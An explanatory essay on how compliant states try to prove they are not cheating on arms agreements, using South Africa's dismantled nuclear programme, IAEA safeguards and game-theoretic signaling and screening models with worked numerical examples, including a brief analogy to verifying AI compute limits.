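# Costly transparency: how compliant states try to prove they are not cheating

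## Why is it hard for a state to prove that it is not cheating?

A state that signs an arms agreement promises to stay within some limit, such as building no nuclear weapons or keeping no more than a certain number of missiles. Other governments cannot see inside its factories and laboratories, so they need ways to check that it is complying, which arms controllers call verification. Inspectors try to catch states that break their promises, but a state that keeps its promise still has to convince others that it has, which can be surprisingly hard.

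South Africa was in this position at the end of 1991. Between 1979 and 1989 it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. In July 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons. By early September it had taken the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. On 30 October it gave a list of its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, and inspections began in November. These dates come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), published after South Africa's president disclosed the programme in March 1993.

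South Africa's 1991 list did not mention bombs, as Olli Heinonen notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. It did include a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. South Africa did not have to explain where the stock came from or what it had been for, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), an account by a weapons engineer who took part in the inspections. The IAEA's member states had heard rumours of a bomb programme for years, and they asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

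The head of the inspection team described the difficulty years later in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections compiled by PNNL, a US government laboratory. A safe held some hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, cast into ingots. The ingots matched the declaration, but it was unclear how anyone could certify to the world that nothing was missing.

### Proving a negative

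One hidden bomb core would have shown South Africa to be a violator. To show that it was compliant, inspectors would have had to know that there was no core in any vault, barracks or mine in the country. (Mines were a real possibility. South Africa had once stored its first device in a disused coal mine.)

A search that finds no evidence of cheating may prove little, even when inspectors go to the right place with a cooperative host. In 1992, acting on a tip, IAEA inspectors asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert. They found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, which their hosts described as a store and workshop, and they took environmental samples. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anyone had used the site to test nuclear explosives. That was true, since no test ever took place there. But South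 Africa had sunk two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for such tests, and the report does not mention them.

The game theorist Barry O'Neill set out the reasoning behind this asymmetry in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991). Let *p* be the probability an observer gives to a violation before looking. Let *L* be the strength of the new evidence: the chance of seeing it if the state is a violator, divided by the chance of seeing it if the state is compliant. The observer should then believe in a violation with probability

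*Lp* / (*Lp* + 1 − *p*).

Finding a hidden bomb core would make an observer almost certain that a state is cheating, whatever the observer believed before, because a compliant state has no core to find. A clean inspection is much weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the observer starts with a 50 percent suspicion of cheating, that an inspection would expose a real violator 30 percent of the time, and that it never wrongly implicates a compliant state. A violator is then 0.7 times as likely as a compliant state to produce a clean result, so one clean inspection lowers the suspicion from 50 percent to 41 percent. Lowering it below 10 percent takes seven clean inspections, even if each has an independent chance of exposing a violator. In practice, a violator learns where inspectors look and hides things elsewhere, so an eighth visit to the same site may provide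 almost no new evidence. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and it aims for credible assurance instead.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything. Participants in the PNNL recollections remember working out these terms in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, after a debate in which they decided that correctness did not imply completeness.

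Checking correctness and checking completeness call for different work. In South Africa, inspectors checked correctness by measuring the uranium on the country's list. To check completeness, they had to work out what should have been on the list, so they reconstructed the entire output of two enrichment plants. The uranium-235 that enters a plant leaves in the enriched product or the depleted leftovers, except for what stays behind in pipes and waste. If the amounts do not balance, the cause may be poor measurement or a secret stock.

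In 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the material balances of both plants. It offered the innocent explanation that managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the leftovers, which they thought nearly worthless. In the same document it reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Both statements were accurate, but a suspicious reader could have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The IAEA made four more visits and closely examined thousands of plant records before finding it "reasonable to conclude" in 1993 that the balance was consistent at the plant that had made the bomb material. The discrepancy at the other plant was still unresolved.

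The IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, is meant to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. A treaty member accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, but before the 1990s inspectors concentrated on what the state had declared. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member with such an agreement in force. In 1995, according to the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement by which a state gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

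The IAEA now words its annual findings accordingly. For some states it concludes only that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use, and for others that *all* material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), published in June by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that 75 states have the broader conclusion. Another 63 have the same agreements in force and are still waiting for the IAEA to finish its evaluation. The wait is no reason to suspect them, because the evaluation is slow even for a willing state. Kelley reports that the IAEA officially finished verifying the correctness of South Africa's declaration by 1995, but it first drew the broader conclusion for the country in 2010. Part of the delay was legal, since South Africa adopted its Additional Protocol only in 2002.

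Inspectors may also be unable to check the correctness of a declaration, such as whether declared material is still where it should be. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, as AFP reported in Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. Iran had declared this uranium, but since the strikes it has refused inspectors access to the damaged sites, and a year later they still could not say what had become of it.

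### When the same equipment serves both purposes

Finding something is not always decisive either, because much of the relevant technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and forbidden uses. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant made the uranium for its bombs, but it also made fuel for a research reactor and material to blend into fuel for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town. The presence of highly enriched uranium therefore did not by itself prove that there was a weapons programme. The amount gave the programme away to experienced observers. The team's head recalled that nobody would have made so much just to fuel the research reactor, and that the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves if South Africa had not confessed. The machine tools and presses that had shaped bomb parts were also dual-use, and later went to ordinary factories. The IAEA monitored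 some of them until 2004.

The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence. Developers produce large AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, thousands of which are housed in warehouses called data centers. The computation that produces a model is called a training run and can last for weeks or months. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. For example, ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, carry out nearly 10^26 operations in a hundred days. A compute threshold is a limit on the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts it as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can yet measure danger well enough to write it into a treaty. The chips that could run a forbidden training job also answer customers' questions and do scientific work, so seeing a full data center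 reveals little about whether a state is cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates completeness into two parts: a state must have no undeclared large-scale uses of its declared computing clusters, and no undeclared clusters.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government must eventually act on its judgment of whether another state is complying, and it may wrongly trust a violator or punish a compliant state. How often it makes these mistakes depends partly on the inspections' detection rate (the chance of exposing a violator that has opened up to them) and false alarm rate (the chance of wrongly implicating a compliant state). Officials like to quote only the detection rate. O'Neill points out that anyone can achieve perfect detection by accusing every state. The false alarm rate would then also be 100 percent, and the treaty would collapse because a state that expects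 punishment either way has little reason to comply.

Iraq's history shows the consequences of both missing a violation and rejecting evidence of compliance. In the 1980s Iraq worked towards a bomb while its safeguards agreement was in force, and the IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Kelley writes that by 2003 inspectors had thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained, but the United States and its partners invaded anyway.

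When a government should accuse another state of cheating depends on how much each possible error would harm it. O'Neill's general rule compares the expected value of accusing with that of staying silent. If trusting a violator does harm *M* and accusing a compliant state does harm *F*, the government should accuse once the probability of a violation exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If trusting a violator is nine times as bad as accusing a compliant state, the threshold is 10 percent. In the earlier example, a clean inspection lowered the estimated probability that the compliant state was cheating to 41 percent. That is still far above the threshold, so a reasonable neighbour would accuse the state even though it has done nothing wrong.

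Observers' initial suspicion matters just as much, because two of them can read the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree if one distrusted the state to begin with. A state with a worse reputation therefore has to prove more. South Africa's government had won a good deal of trust by 1993, and the country kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under ordinary inspection. Libya had no such trust when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme ten years later, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process.

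### What a state can do to be believed

A state's easiest option is to say that it is complying. Governments do this routinely, but a violator can say the same thing just as easily, so the statement is weak evidence.

A state can also accept the inspections it owes. This is better evidence of compliance, but how much better depends on which sites the state has to open. Before 1991 South Africa owed the IAEA access to a research reactor, a neighbouring laboratory complex and the Koeberg power station. Inspectors visited them regularly and never found any weapons work, because South Africa was building its bombs elsewhere. Refusing the inspectors would have raised suspicion, but admitting them gave other states almost no evidence about whether South Africa was building bombs.

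A state can also volunteer more than it owes, by opening a site that no agreement covers or handing over records it had a right to keep. IAEA inspectors came to call one form of this a transparency visit, an informal visit by invitation that spares both sides a formal demand. (The agency has a right to demand special inspections. Kelley counts two minor attempts to use it, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.) Such openness is costly transparency when the state gives up money, security or trade secrets to show that it complies. Whether it convinces anyone depends on whether a violator would find it worthwhile to do the same. A voluntary step can also create new obligations. A state chooses whether to sign an Additional Protocol, but once the protocol is in force, the state owes the access it grants.

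A state can volunteer some information while keeping other information secret. During the 1992 inquiry, South Africa supplied more operating records than it had first offered and said it would open any location the IAEA named. But it withheld the names of its foreign uranium suppliers, and for another half a year it said nothing about the bombs it had built. Keeping the bombs secret broke no rule, so South Africa was still compliant.

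South Africa had a weapons programme and ended it, which put it in a different position from a state that never had one. Strictly speaking, it had not violated the treaty, since it built its bombs before joining, whereas Iraq and Libya broke commitments they had already made. But all three had a past programme to account for. Such a programme is a lasting reason for suspicion, and the engineers keep their knowledge after the bombs are gone. It also leaves things that inspectors can examine, such as uranium to weigh, logbooks to match against parts, and a test shaft to fill with concrete. A state that never began has no bombs to dismantle in front of witnesses and no past programme to disclose, so it can only offer access to places where there is nothing to find.

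## When does openness tell compliant states from cheats?

Other governments can take voluntary access as evidence of compliance only if a violator would have refused to grant it. Economists worked out when such an inference holds while studying how employers choose workers.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence describes employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his simplest example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that threshold raises a worker's pay by 1, but it costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers get the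 education.

Education is a signal in this example, meaning an action from which others infer something they cannot see directly. The outcome is called a separating equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing course alone, and it is separating because the two groups act differently, which lets employers tell them apart. If employers asked for much less education, both groups might get it, and employers could no longer use a degree to distinguish them. Economists call a stable outcome of that kind a pooling equilibrium. Separation is possible here only because education costs the less productive workers more than it costs the others.

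### Sunk costs, tied hands and warranties

Governments have a similar problem when they want others to believe a threat or a promise. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two solutions. A government can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it goes back on its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. *Introduction*, a book chapter on American security commitments (Reiter 2025), traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. Only tied hands change what the government wants to do next, because sunk costs are gone whatever it does.

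A sunk cost has to be large to separate one type of state from another. In lecture notes from *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a crisis in which a challenger threatens a defender. Victory is worth 10 to the challenger and the status quo is worth 0. The sunk cost of escalating is 5 for a resolute challenger and 11 for an irresolute one. An irresolute challenger would lose by escalating even if the defender were certain to give way, so any challenger that escalates must be resolute. If the irresolute challenger's sunk cost is 7 instead, it gains 3 from a successful bluff, and escalation no longer fully separates the two types.

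The signal with the smaller payoff losses still does some good. When the defender initially thinks the challenger is probably not resolute enough to be worth yielding to, the irresolute challenger bluffs some of the time and the defender resists some of the time. The defender resists half of all challenges if escalating leaves the challengers' payoffs unchanged, but only 15 percent if it lowers them by 5 and 7. Because bluffing now lowers the bluffer's payoff, less resistance is enough to discourage it, and war becomes less likely.

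Slantchev's everyday example is a car warranty. The maker of a good car can offer ten years of free repairs because it expects to make few of them. The maker of a bad car offers only two years because it would have to keep paying for repairs. The cost of providing the same warranty therefore depends on the car's quality, which the buyer cannot see.

A compliant state and a violator may spend the same amount of money and give up the same trade secrets when they host inspectors, but the violator also risks having its cheating discovered. Openness to inspection is therefore more like a warranty, which is more expensive for sellers of faulty products, than like a degree, which is harder for weaker students to earn.

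### A small model of opening up

How much this difference matters depends on how good the inspections are. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A state chooses whether to open its facilities, and staying closed is worth 0. Opening lowers its payoff by *k*. If the inspectors raise no alarm, other governments believe the state, and it gains *B*. If they raise one, the state forfeits *B* and suffers a further harm *F*, such as sanctions. (*F* is the harm to the accused state here, but in O'Neill's rule in the previous section it was the harm to the accuser.) The detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*.

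A compliant state opens if

(1 − *f*)*B* − *fF* − *k* ≥ 0.

A violator stays closed if

(1 − *d*)*B* − *dF* − *k* ≤ 0.

Collecting the terms in *f* turns the first condition into *f*(*B* + *F*) ≤ *B* − *k*, and the second becomes *d*(*B* + *F*) ≥ *B* − *k* in the same way. Openness therefore separates the two kinds of state when

*f* ≤ (*B* − *k*) / (*B* + *F*) ≤ *d*.

The middle term is the highest chance of an alarm at which opening up is still worthwhile. For openness to tell the two apart, a compliant state's chance of an alarm must be below that level and a violator's must be above it.

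Let *B* be 10, *F* be 20 and *f* be 0.05. If opening costs 2, the middle term is 8/30, or about 0.27. Inspections that expose 60 percent of violators then separate compliant states from cheats, while inspections that expose 10 percent do not. The table shows what each state gets by opening and how the result changes as the cost rises.

| Cost of opening (*k*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Compliant state gets | Violator gets | Who opens |
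|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6.5 | −10 | Compliant state only |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 5 | Both |
| 7.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | Compliant state only |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −2 | Neither |

With weak inspections, then, a state can restore separation by raising the cost of its openness, but only within a narrow range. When *d* is 0.1, the cost must lie between 7 and 8.5. Below that range the violator opens too, and above it even the compliant state stays closed. The width of the range is (*d* − *f*)(*B* + *F*), which is 1.5 here. If inspectors were as likely to accuse a compliant state as a violator, the width would be zero, and no cost would separate the two.

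A higher cost of opening also reduces the compliant state's gain from 6.5 to 0.9. Better inspections would avoid this loss. If the detection rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, a cost of 2 is enough to keep the violator closed, and the compliant state still gains 6.5. At a detection rate of 60 percent, the violator would stay closed even if opening were free. Openness separates the two states mainly because they risk different amounts by opening, and a large *k* helps only where that difference is small.

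Heavier penalties can also make up for weak detection, up to a point. With *d* at 0.1 and *k* at 2, raising *F* from 20 to 100 means that a violator expects to lose 3 by opening. The compliant state still opens, but it expects to gain only 2.5 because it has a one in twenty chance of being wrongly penalized. If *F* exceeds 150, the compliant state stays closed too.

The detection rate in the model depends on what access the state offers. The same inspectors might have an excellent chance of exposing a violator at one site and none at another. A violator that can choose what to open will choose places like South Africa's inspected reactors, where *d* is hardly higher than *f*. Observers learn more if they choose the sites themselves, or if the state opens the places where a violator would have had the most to fear.

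### What a clean inspection proves if everyone opens

When separation is complete, compliant states open to inspection and cheats refuse, so other governments can conclude that a state is compliant from its decision to open, before any inspection takes place. When both kinds of state open, because a treaty obliges them to or because detection is weak, other governments learn nothing from the decision and have to rely entirely on the inspection.

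Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent suspicion of cheating. With *d* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.05, a violator has a 40 percent chance of passing the inspection and a compliant state has a 95 percent chance. O'Neill's formula then gives the probability of cheating after a clean result:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15.

The suspicion has halved. But with *d* at 0.1, a violator passes 90 percent of the time and the suspicion falls only to 29 percent, so a state that went to great trouble to host those inspectors would gain almost nothing.

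An alarm is also weaker evidence of cheating when inspections are poor. It raises the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 30 percent to 84 percent with the better inspections, but only to 46 percent with the worse ones. Governments would then have to decide whether to punish a state that was more likely compliant than not.

### Acting on alarms that are probably false

If only compliant states open, every alarm is false, and a government that understands this has no reason to punish a state after an alarm. But if violators expect the government to ignore alarms, they can open without risk, giving up 2 to gain trust worth 10. They will then open too, and openness will no longer distinguish compliant states from violators.

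To deter violators from imitating compliant states' openness, the government has to commit in advance to act on alarms, including those it has good reason to think are false. Fearon calls this kind of commitment "tying hands". It is uncomfortable for the government, because the states it would end up punishing are the ones that cooperated.

Without such a commitment, openness may still partly separate compliant states from violators. In the same example, suspicion is 30 percent, the detection rate is 60 percent and opening costs 2. If the government wants to act once the probability of cheating reaches 10 percent, as in the previous section, an alarm is just credible enough to act on when about 2 percent of violators open. If the government instead thinks trusting a violator is no worse than accusing a compliant state, about a fifth of violators have to open before it takes alarms seriously.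 A government that greatly fears missing a violator therefore needs less of a commitment than one that does not.

It also does not have to punish every time. Deterrence depends on the chance of an alarm multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on it. With the same numbers, that product has to reach 0.27, so governments must act on at least 44 percent of alarms if the detection rate is 0.6, and at least 89 percent if it is 0.3. If they act on only a third of alarms, even inspections with the higher detection rate fail to keep violators out.

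*Enforcement* (2022), a book chapter on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, describes a system with no formal enforcement mechanism, in which states always choose whether to punish a violator. States that violate the NPT routinely face pressure and sometimes economic sanctions, but other states overlook some violations. A violator that expects to go unpunished may therefore reasonably admit even competent inspectors.

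Repeated dealings offer one way to make punishment believable. Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a relationship in which one side can deceive the other repeatedly, and each deception stays hidden unless the other side inspects. Detection either ends the relationship or triggers a punishment of limited length, and both arrangements can support the same thresholds for inspecting. This matters for arms agreements because few governments would break off relations permanently over one ambiguous instrument reading from an inspection. A threat to suspend cooperation for a period is easier to believe, and a falsely accused state can recover from the suspension.

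### Why suspicion has to be high and punishment moderate

Scott Helfstein built a model of nuclear inspections in *Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions* (Nonproliferation Review, 2009) to explain why the historical record does not consistently fit the common assumption that compliant states will welcome inspectors to prove their innocence and proliferators will obstruct them. If that assumption were generally true, governments could infer guilt from a refusal.

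In Helfstein's model, a state chooses how far to cooperate with inspectors. Their work may reveal that it has complied, reveal that it has been building weapons, or leave the matter ambiguous. Effective inspections impose opportunity costs or reduce secrecy, and other governments decide whether to punish. Helfstein finds that proliferators and nonproliferators separate only when proliferation is likely and the cost of punishment is moderate.

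The simpler model above shows why both conditions might be needed, starting with suspicion. A government that acts only when it puts the probability of cheating at 10 percent or more will leave a closed state alone if its estimate is 5 percent. A compliant state then already gets most of the benefit of being trusted, so it has no reason to pay for inspections. If violators also stay closed, being closed reveals nothing, so the government keeps its 5 percent estimate and the outcome is stable. If the estimate were 30 percent, the same government would punish a state that stayed closed, and a compliant state would have something to gain by opening.

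If governments punish a state that refuses inspectors as severely as one that fails an inspection, being believed is worth exactly the punishment avoided. An alarm then leaves a state no worse off than a refusal would have, apart from the cost of opening. With *k* at 2, *d* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.05, a compliant state opens once the punishment exceeds about 2.1. A violator opens once it exceeds 5, because a 40 percent chance of escaping punishment is then worth more than the cost of letting the inspectors in. Only punishments between 2.1 and 5 separate the two, since both states stay closed below that range and both open above it.

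Governments could widen this range by punishing exposure more heavily than refusal. If a state that fails an inspection suffers an extra 20, the violator does not open until the punishment for refusing exceeds 35. The compliant state's threshold rises slightly, to about 3.2, because it now runs a small risk of the extra penalty. Graduated sanctions therefore help distinguish compliant states from violators better than severe sanctions applied equally to every suspected state.

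Helfstein compares his predictions with real cases, including South Africa, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Iraq, and concludes that they support the model. Some details fit well. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had inherited Soviet weapons that they could have kept as a deterrent, but both had fragile economies and wanted aid and better relations with the United States, so they had much to gain from being believed. But the comparison is a fairly weak test of the model. There are no numerical measures of how suspicious a government was or how severe a punishment it threatened, and an analyst who already knows how a case ended has to judge whether the punishment was "moderate". The model is more useful as a warning against assuming that a refusal proves guilt.

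Another nuclear model, by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, supports that warning. In it, a state may have a bomb, and its enemy can destroy its bomb-making facilities. A state without a bomb can avoid an attack by allowing inspections. If it refuses, the enemy has to rely on imperfect intelligence. Depending on the circumstances, states with and without a bomb may act differently (separating) or alike (pooling). A state without a bomb may prefer to keep its enemy guessing, or may even want to be attacked in order to win support at home and abroad.

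### When the suspicious government moves first

In these models, the suspected state decides whether to open and others interpret what it does. A powerful government can also take the initiative by designing a choice that different kinds of state will answer differently. Economists call this screening. Slantchev illustrates it with King Solomon, who faced two women claiming the same baby and proposed to cut it in half. The real mother gave up her claim to save the child, and so revealed herself. (Slantchev adds that the other woman was foolish. Had she said the same thing, Solomon would have learned nothing.)

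Verdier (2008), in *Sanctions as revelation regimes*, applies screening to economic sanctions. The sanctioning government wants another state, the target, to do something, but does not know whether the target would give up a little or a lot by complying. It offers a reward for complying and threatens a sanction for defying. A target complies if the reward it would gain plus the sanction it would avoid are worth more than what it would give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of target would give up 4 and the other 9. If the reward and sanction together are worth less than 4, neither kind complies. Between 4 and 9, only the first kind complies, so the government learns which kind it faces. Above 9, both comply and it learns nothing.

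Verdier calls the middle arrangement a revelation regime. On this view, a sanction that a target defies has not necessarily failed, because the high-cost target was meant to defy it. He calls the arrangement that makes everyone comply "blind compliance" and an offer too weak to tempt anyone a "sham offer".

The best choice depends on what each arrangement would cost the sanctioning government. Threatened sanctions are free if everybody complies, because they are never carried out, whereas rewards always have to be paid. But threats can only go so far, because the target may choose war over a sanction that is worse than war. If war would be ruinous for the target, the government can therefore get blind compliance at little cost with threats alone. If war is less daunting, the government has to add rewards large enough for the most reluctant target, and so overpays a target that would have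 settled for less. A revelation regime avoids this overpayment, but the government has to actually impose sanctions on a high-cost target. It works best when sanctions cost the government little and the target is probably low-cost.

South Korea in 1976 is Verdier's example of blind compliance. Months after ratifying the NPT, it announced plans to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to block fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised not to withdraw its troops. In Verdier's reading, Washington had too much at stake in the alliance to risk a public test of South Korea's determination, so it offered enough to make either kind of government comply. His example of a sham offer is the League of Nations' response to Italy's 1935 invasion of Abyssinia, when members embargoed arms and strategic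 materials but not oil. Verdier chose these cases because they fit the model, and presents them as illustrations, not proof.

Screening of this kind sorts states by how much they would lose by meeting a demand, not by whether they are cheating. Suppose the sanctioning government demands access to a military laboratory. A violator would refuse because of what inspectors might discover, but a compliant state might have as much to lose if the laboratory holds an unrelated secret, and it would refuse too. The government would learn from a refusal that the state has a lot to lose from granting access, but not why.

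Verdier also has to assume that the sanctioning government will do what it said. The government makes its offer before the target acts, and once the target has complied, the government could save money by withholding the reward. Verdier assumes it won't, because it expects to deal with other targets later and wants to protect its reputation. A state that doubts this has less reason to comply, even if complying would be easy.

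### Making future cheating more expensive

All these models concern what a state is or has already done. Governments also worry about what a compliant state might do in the future, and a signal about the present may not reassure them. The political scientist William Spaniel argues on the blog The Duck of Minerva that inspections matter most for this second worry. He says they make a promise not to build weapons believable by raising the cost of building them.

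His argument starts from a bargain in which a rival persuades a state not to build a bomb by conceding as much as the bomb would have won the state, minus the cost of building it. If a bomb would win concessions worth 10, and building one secretly at an existing plant would cost 2, the rival has to offer 8. If the rival would rather fight than concede more than 6, no bargain is possible. The rival then has to guess whether the state will build a bomb, and the state has to guess whether the rival will attack. If inspectors watch the existing plant, the state could still build a bomb elsewhere, but that would cost 5. The rival then has to offer only 5, which it would rather do than fight, and the state gains nothing by breaking its promise.

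Both the inspected state and its rival may gain from this. By making cheating harder for itself, the inspected state gets a settlement worth 5 instead of a standoff that might end in an attack. But it does not want cheating to become too hard, because if building elsewhere cost 9, the rival would need to offer only 1. So a compliant state has a reason to accept some inspection but resist further inspection, even if it has nothing to hide.

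Spaniel was responding to the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who attribute the 2003 invasion of Iraq to what the United States could not know. In their reply, they agree that the effect of inspections on costs deserves study, but maintain that the information from inspections is crucial. If inspections are good enough, a state knows that others would catch it building weapons and attack, so it does not try. Its rival can then ignore ambiguous evidence, confident that the threat of attack is working. They add that doubts about detecting future attempts might have been enough to cause the war even if the United States had known that Iraq had no programme at the time.

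The two mechanisms can work together, and a small change to the illustrative model shows how. Let an open, compliant state consider cheating, and let *V* be what cheating would gain it after the cost of building. If it cheats, its chance of an alarm rises from *f* to *d*, and each alarm costs it *B* + *F*. Cheating is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*d* − *f*)(*B* + *F*).

In Spaniel's model, inspectors lower *V*, the value of a violation, by closing off the cheapest places to build, while in Debs and Monteiro's they raise *d*, the detection rate. Either change can keep the state from cheating. With the earlier values of *B*, *F* and *f*, a detection rate of 0.6 deters any violation worth less than 16.5, while a rate of 0.1 deters only those worth less than 1.5.

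The cost of opening, *k*, drops out of the inequality because the state has paid it whether or not it cheats, so it does not affect the state's decision to cheat. A very costly gesture might therefore convince others that a state is compliant now without giving them any reason to expect that it will stay compliant.

Slantchev uses the same arithmetic for a case in which nobody can observe compliance directly. He imagines paying North Korea to dismantle its nuclear programme. The chance of success is 60 percent with routine effort and 80 percent with determined effort, which costs North Korea $5 billion more. A bonus for success has to be at least $25 billion to justify the extra effort, because that effort raises the chance of earning it by only 20 percentage points. The less an observable result depends on what a state secretly does, the larger the reward or penalty the other side has to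 attach to it.

A single visit does little about future cheating, since the detection rate falls again once the inspectors leave. Cameras, seals and a standing right for inspectors to return keep the rate up. Accepting them sinks costs and also ties the state's hands, because expelling inspectors later would be conspicuous. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible with military mobilisation, which does both at once. An observer therefore cannot assume that Fearon's results for each kind of signal hold for a mixture.

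## Why do compliant states often stay closed?

A state's refusal to open up proves guilt only if many assumptions hold. Other governments are still tempted to treat it as a confession, because a state with nothing to hide should have little to lose by opening up. Two economists formalized this intuition in 1981, and their argument shows how much it assumes.

### When silence proves guilt

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may state the number or keep quiet, but cannot gain by lying, because anyone can count the apples after the sale and enforce a guarantee.

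Suppose sellers never labelled their boxes with the number of apples inside. Buyers would pay the price of an average box, so a seller with 100 apples would do better by labelling it. Once the fullest boxes are labelled, the average unlabelled box is worth less, so a seller with 99 apples has a reason to label too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only empty boxes go unlabelled. Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels do not prevent it. Buyers would take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

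Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume that the missing facts are very unfavourable, a strategy Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

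In Spence's model, education works as a signal because it costs some workers more than others. By contrast, a label on a box of apples can be free and still convince buyers, because they can check it. A state differs from the apple seller in several ways. If it didn't, every compliant state would open up and only violators would stay closed.

Buyers can check a label by emptying the box, but inspectors cannot empty a whole country.

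Buyers also know that the seller could have told them more, but observers may not know this about a state. In 1991 South Africa could not have provided a complete and reliable material balance, however honest it was, because nobody had systematically checked its measurements of the material left over from enrichment. If observers think a state might lack such records, they cannot treat missing records as proof of guilt.

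Disclosure is also rarely free. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. Suppose every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, an apple is worth 1, and certifying the count costs 10. A seller with 20 apples would keep 10 after paying for the certificate. If everyone with fewer than 20 apples stays silent, an unlabelled box holds 10 apples on average and also sells for 10, so certifying is worthwhile only for sellers with more than 20. If the certificate costs 40, every seller with fewer than 80 apples stays silent, and if it costs more than 50, nobody buys one. As the cost rises, more good boxes go unlabelled, and a buyer can conclude less from a missing label.

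Unravelling also depends on how the audience responds to good news. Every buyer pays more for more apples, so a seller with a full box wants buyers to know it is full. A state that proves it is unarmed may not be rewarded, because a rival could use the proof, or anything else the rival's inspectors noticed, to attack.

### Too little access to reassure, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that when a state gives its rival enough access to see that it is complying, it often reveals other things that would help the rival win a war. They call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, and they use it to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms even though both could save money. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by granting access if access were safe.

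In the model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring state can offer a peaceful settlement or take a costly action, such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces. The state that might arm decides whether to open up to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Opening up makes secret investment easier to detect, but may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict.

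An example with invented numbers, which ignores the discounting of future payoffs, shows how these effects interact. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together, while war would leave the monitoring state with 50 and the other with 40. Peace therefore saves 10. The monitoring state can offer all of this as a reward for compliance, so that the other state gets 50. A secret weapons effort costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the monitoring state can react. Success would be worth 90 to the state that armed. If *t* is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and detection leads to war, cheating is worth

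−1 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × [40*t* + 50(1 − *t*)] = 53 − 9*t*.

Complying is worth 50, so cheating is no better than complying if *t* is at least one third. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites already detect a third of attempts, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they detect only 10 percent, the state that might arm has to accept inspections for a deal to work.

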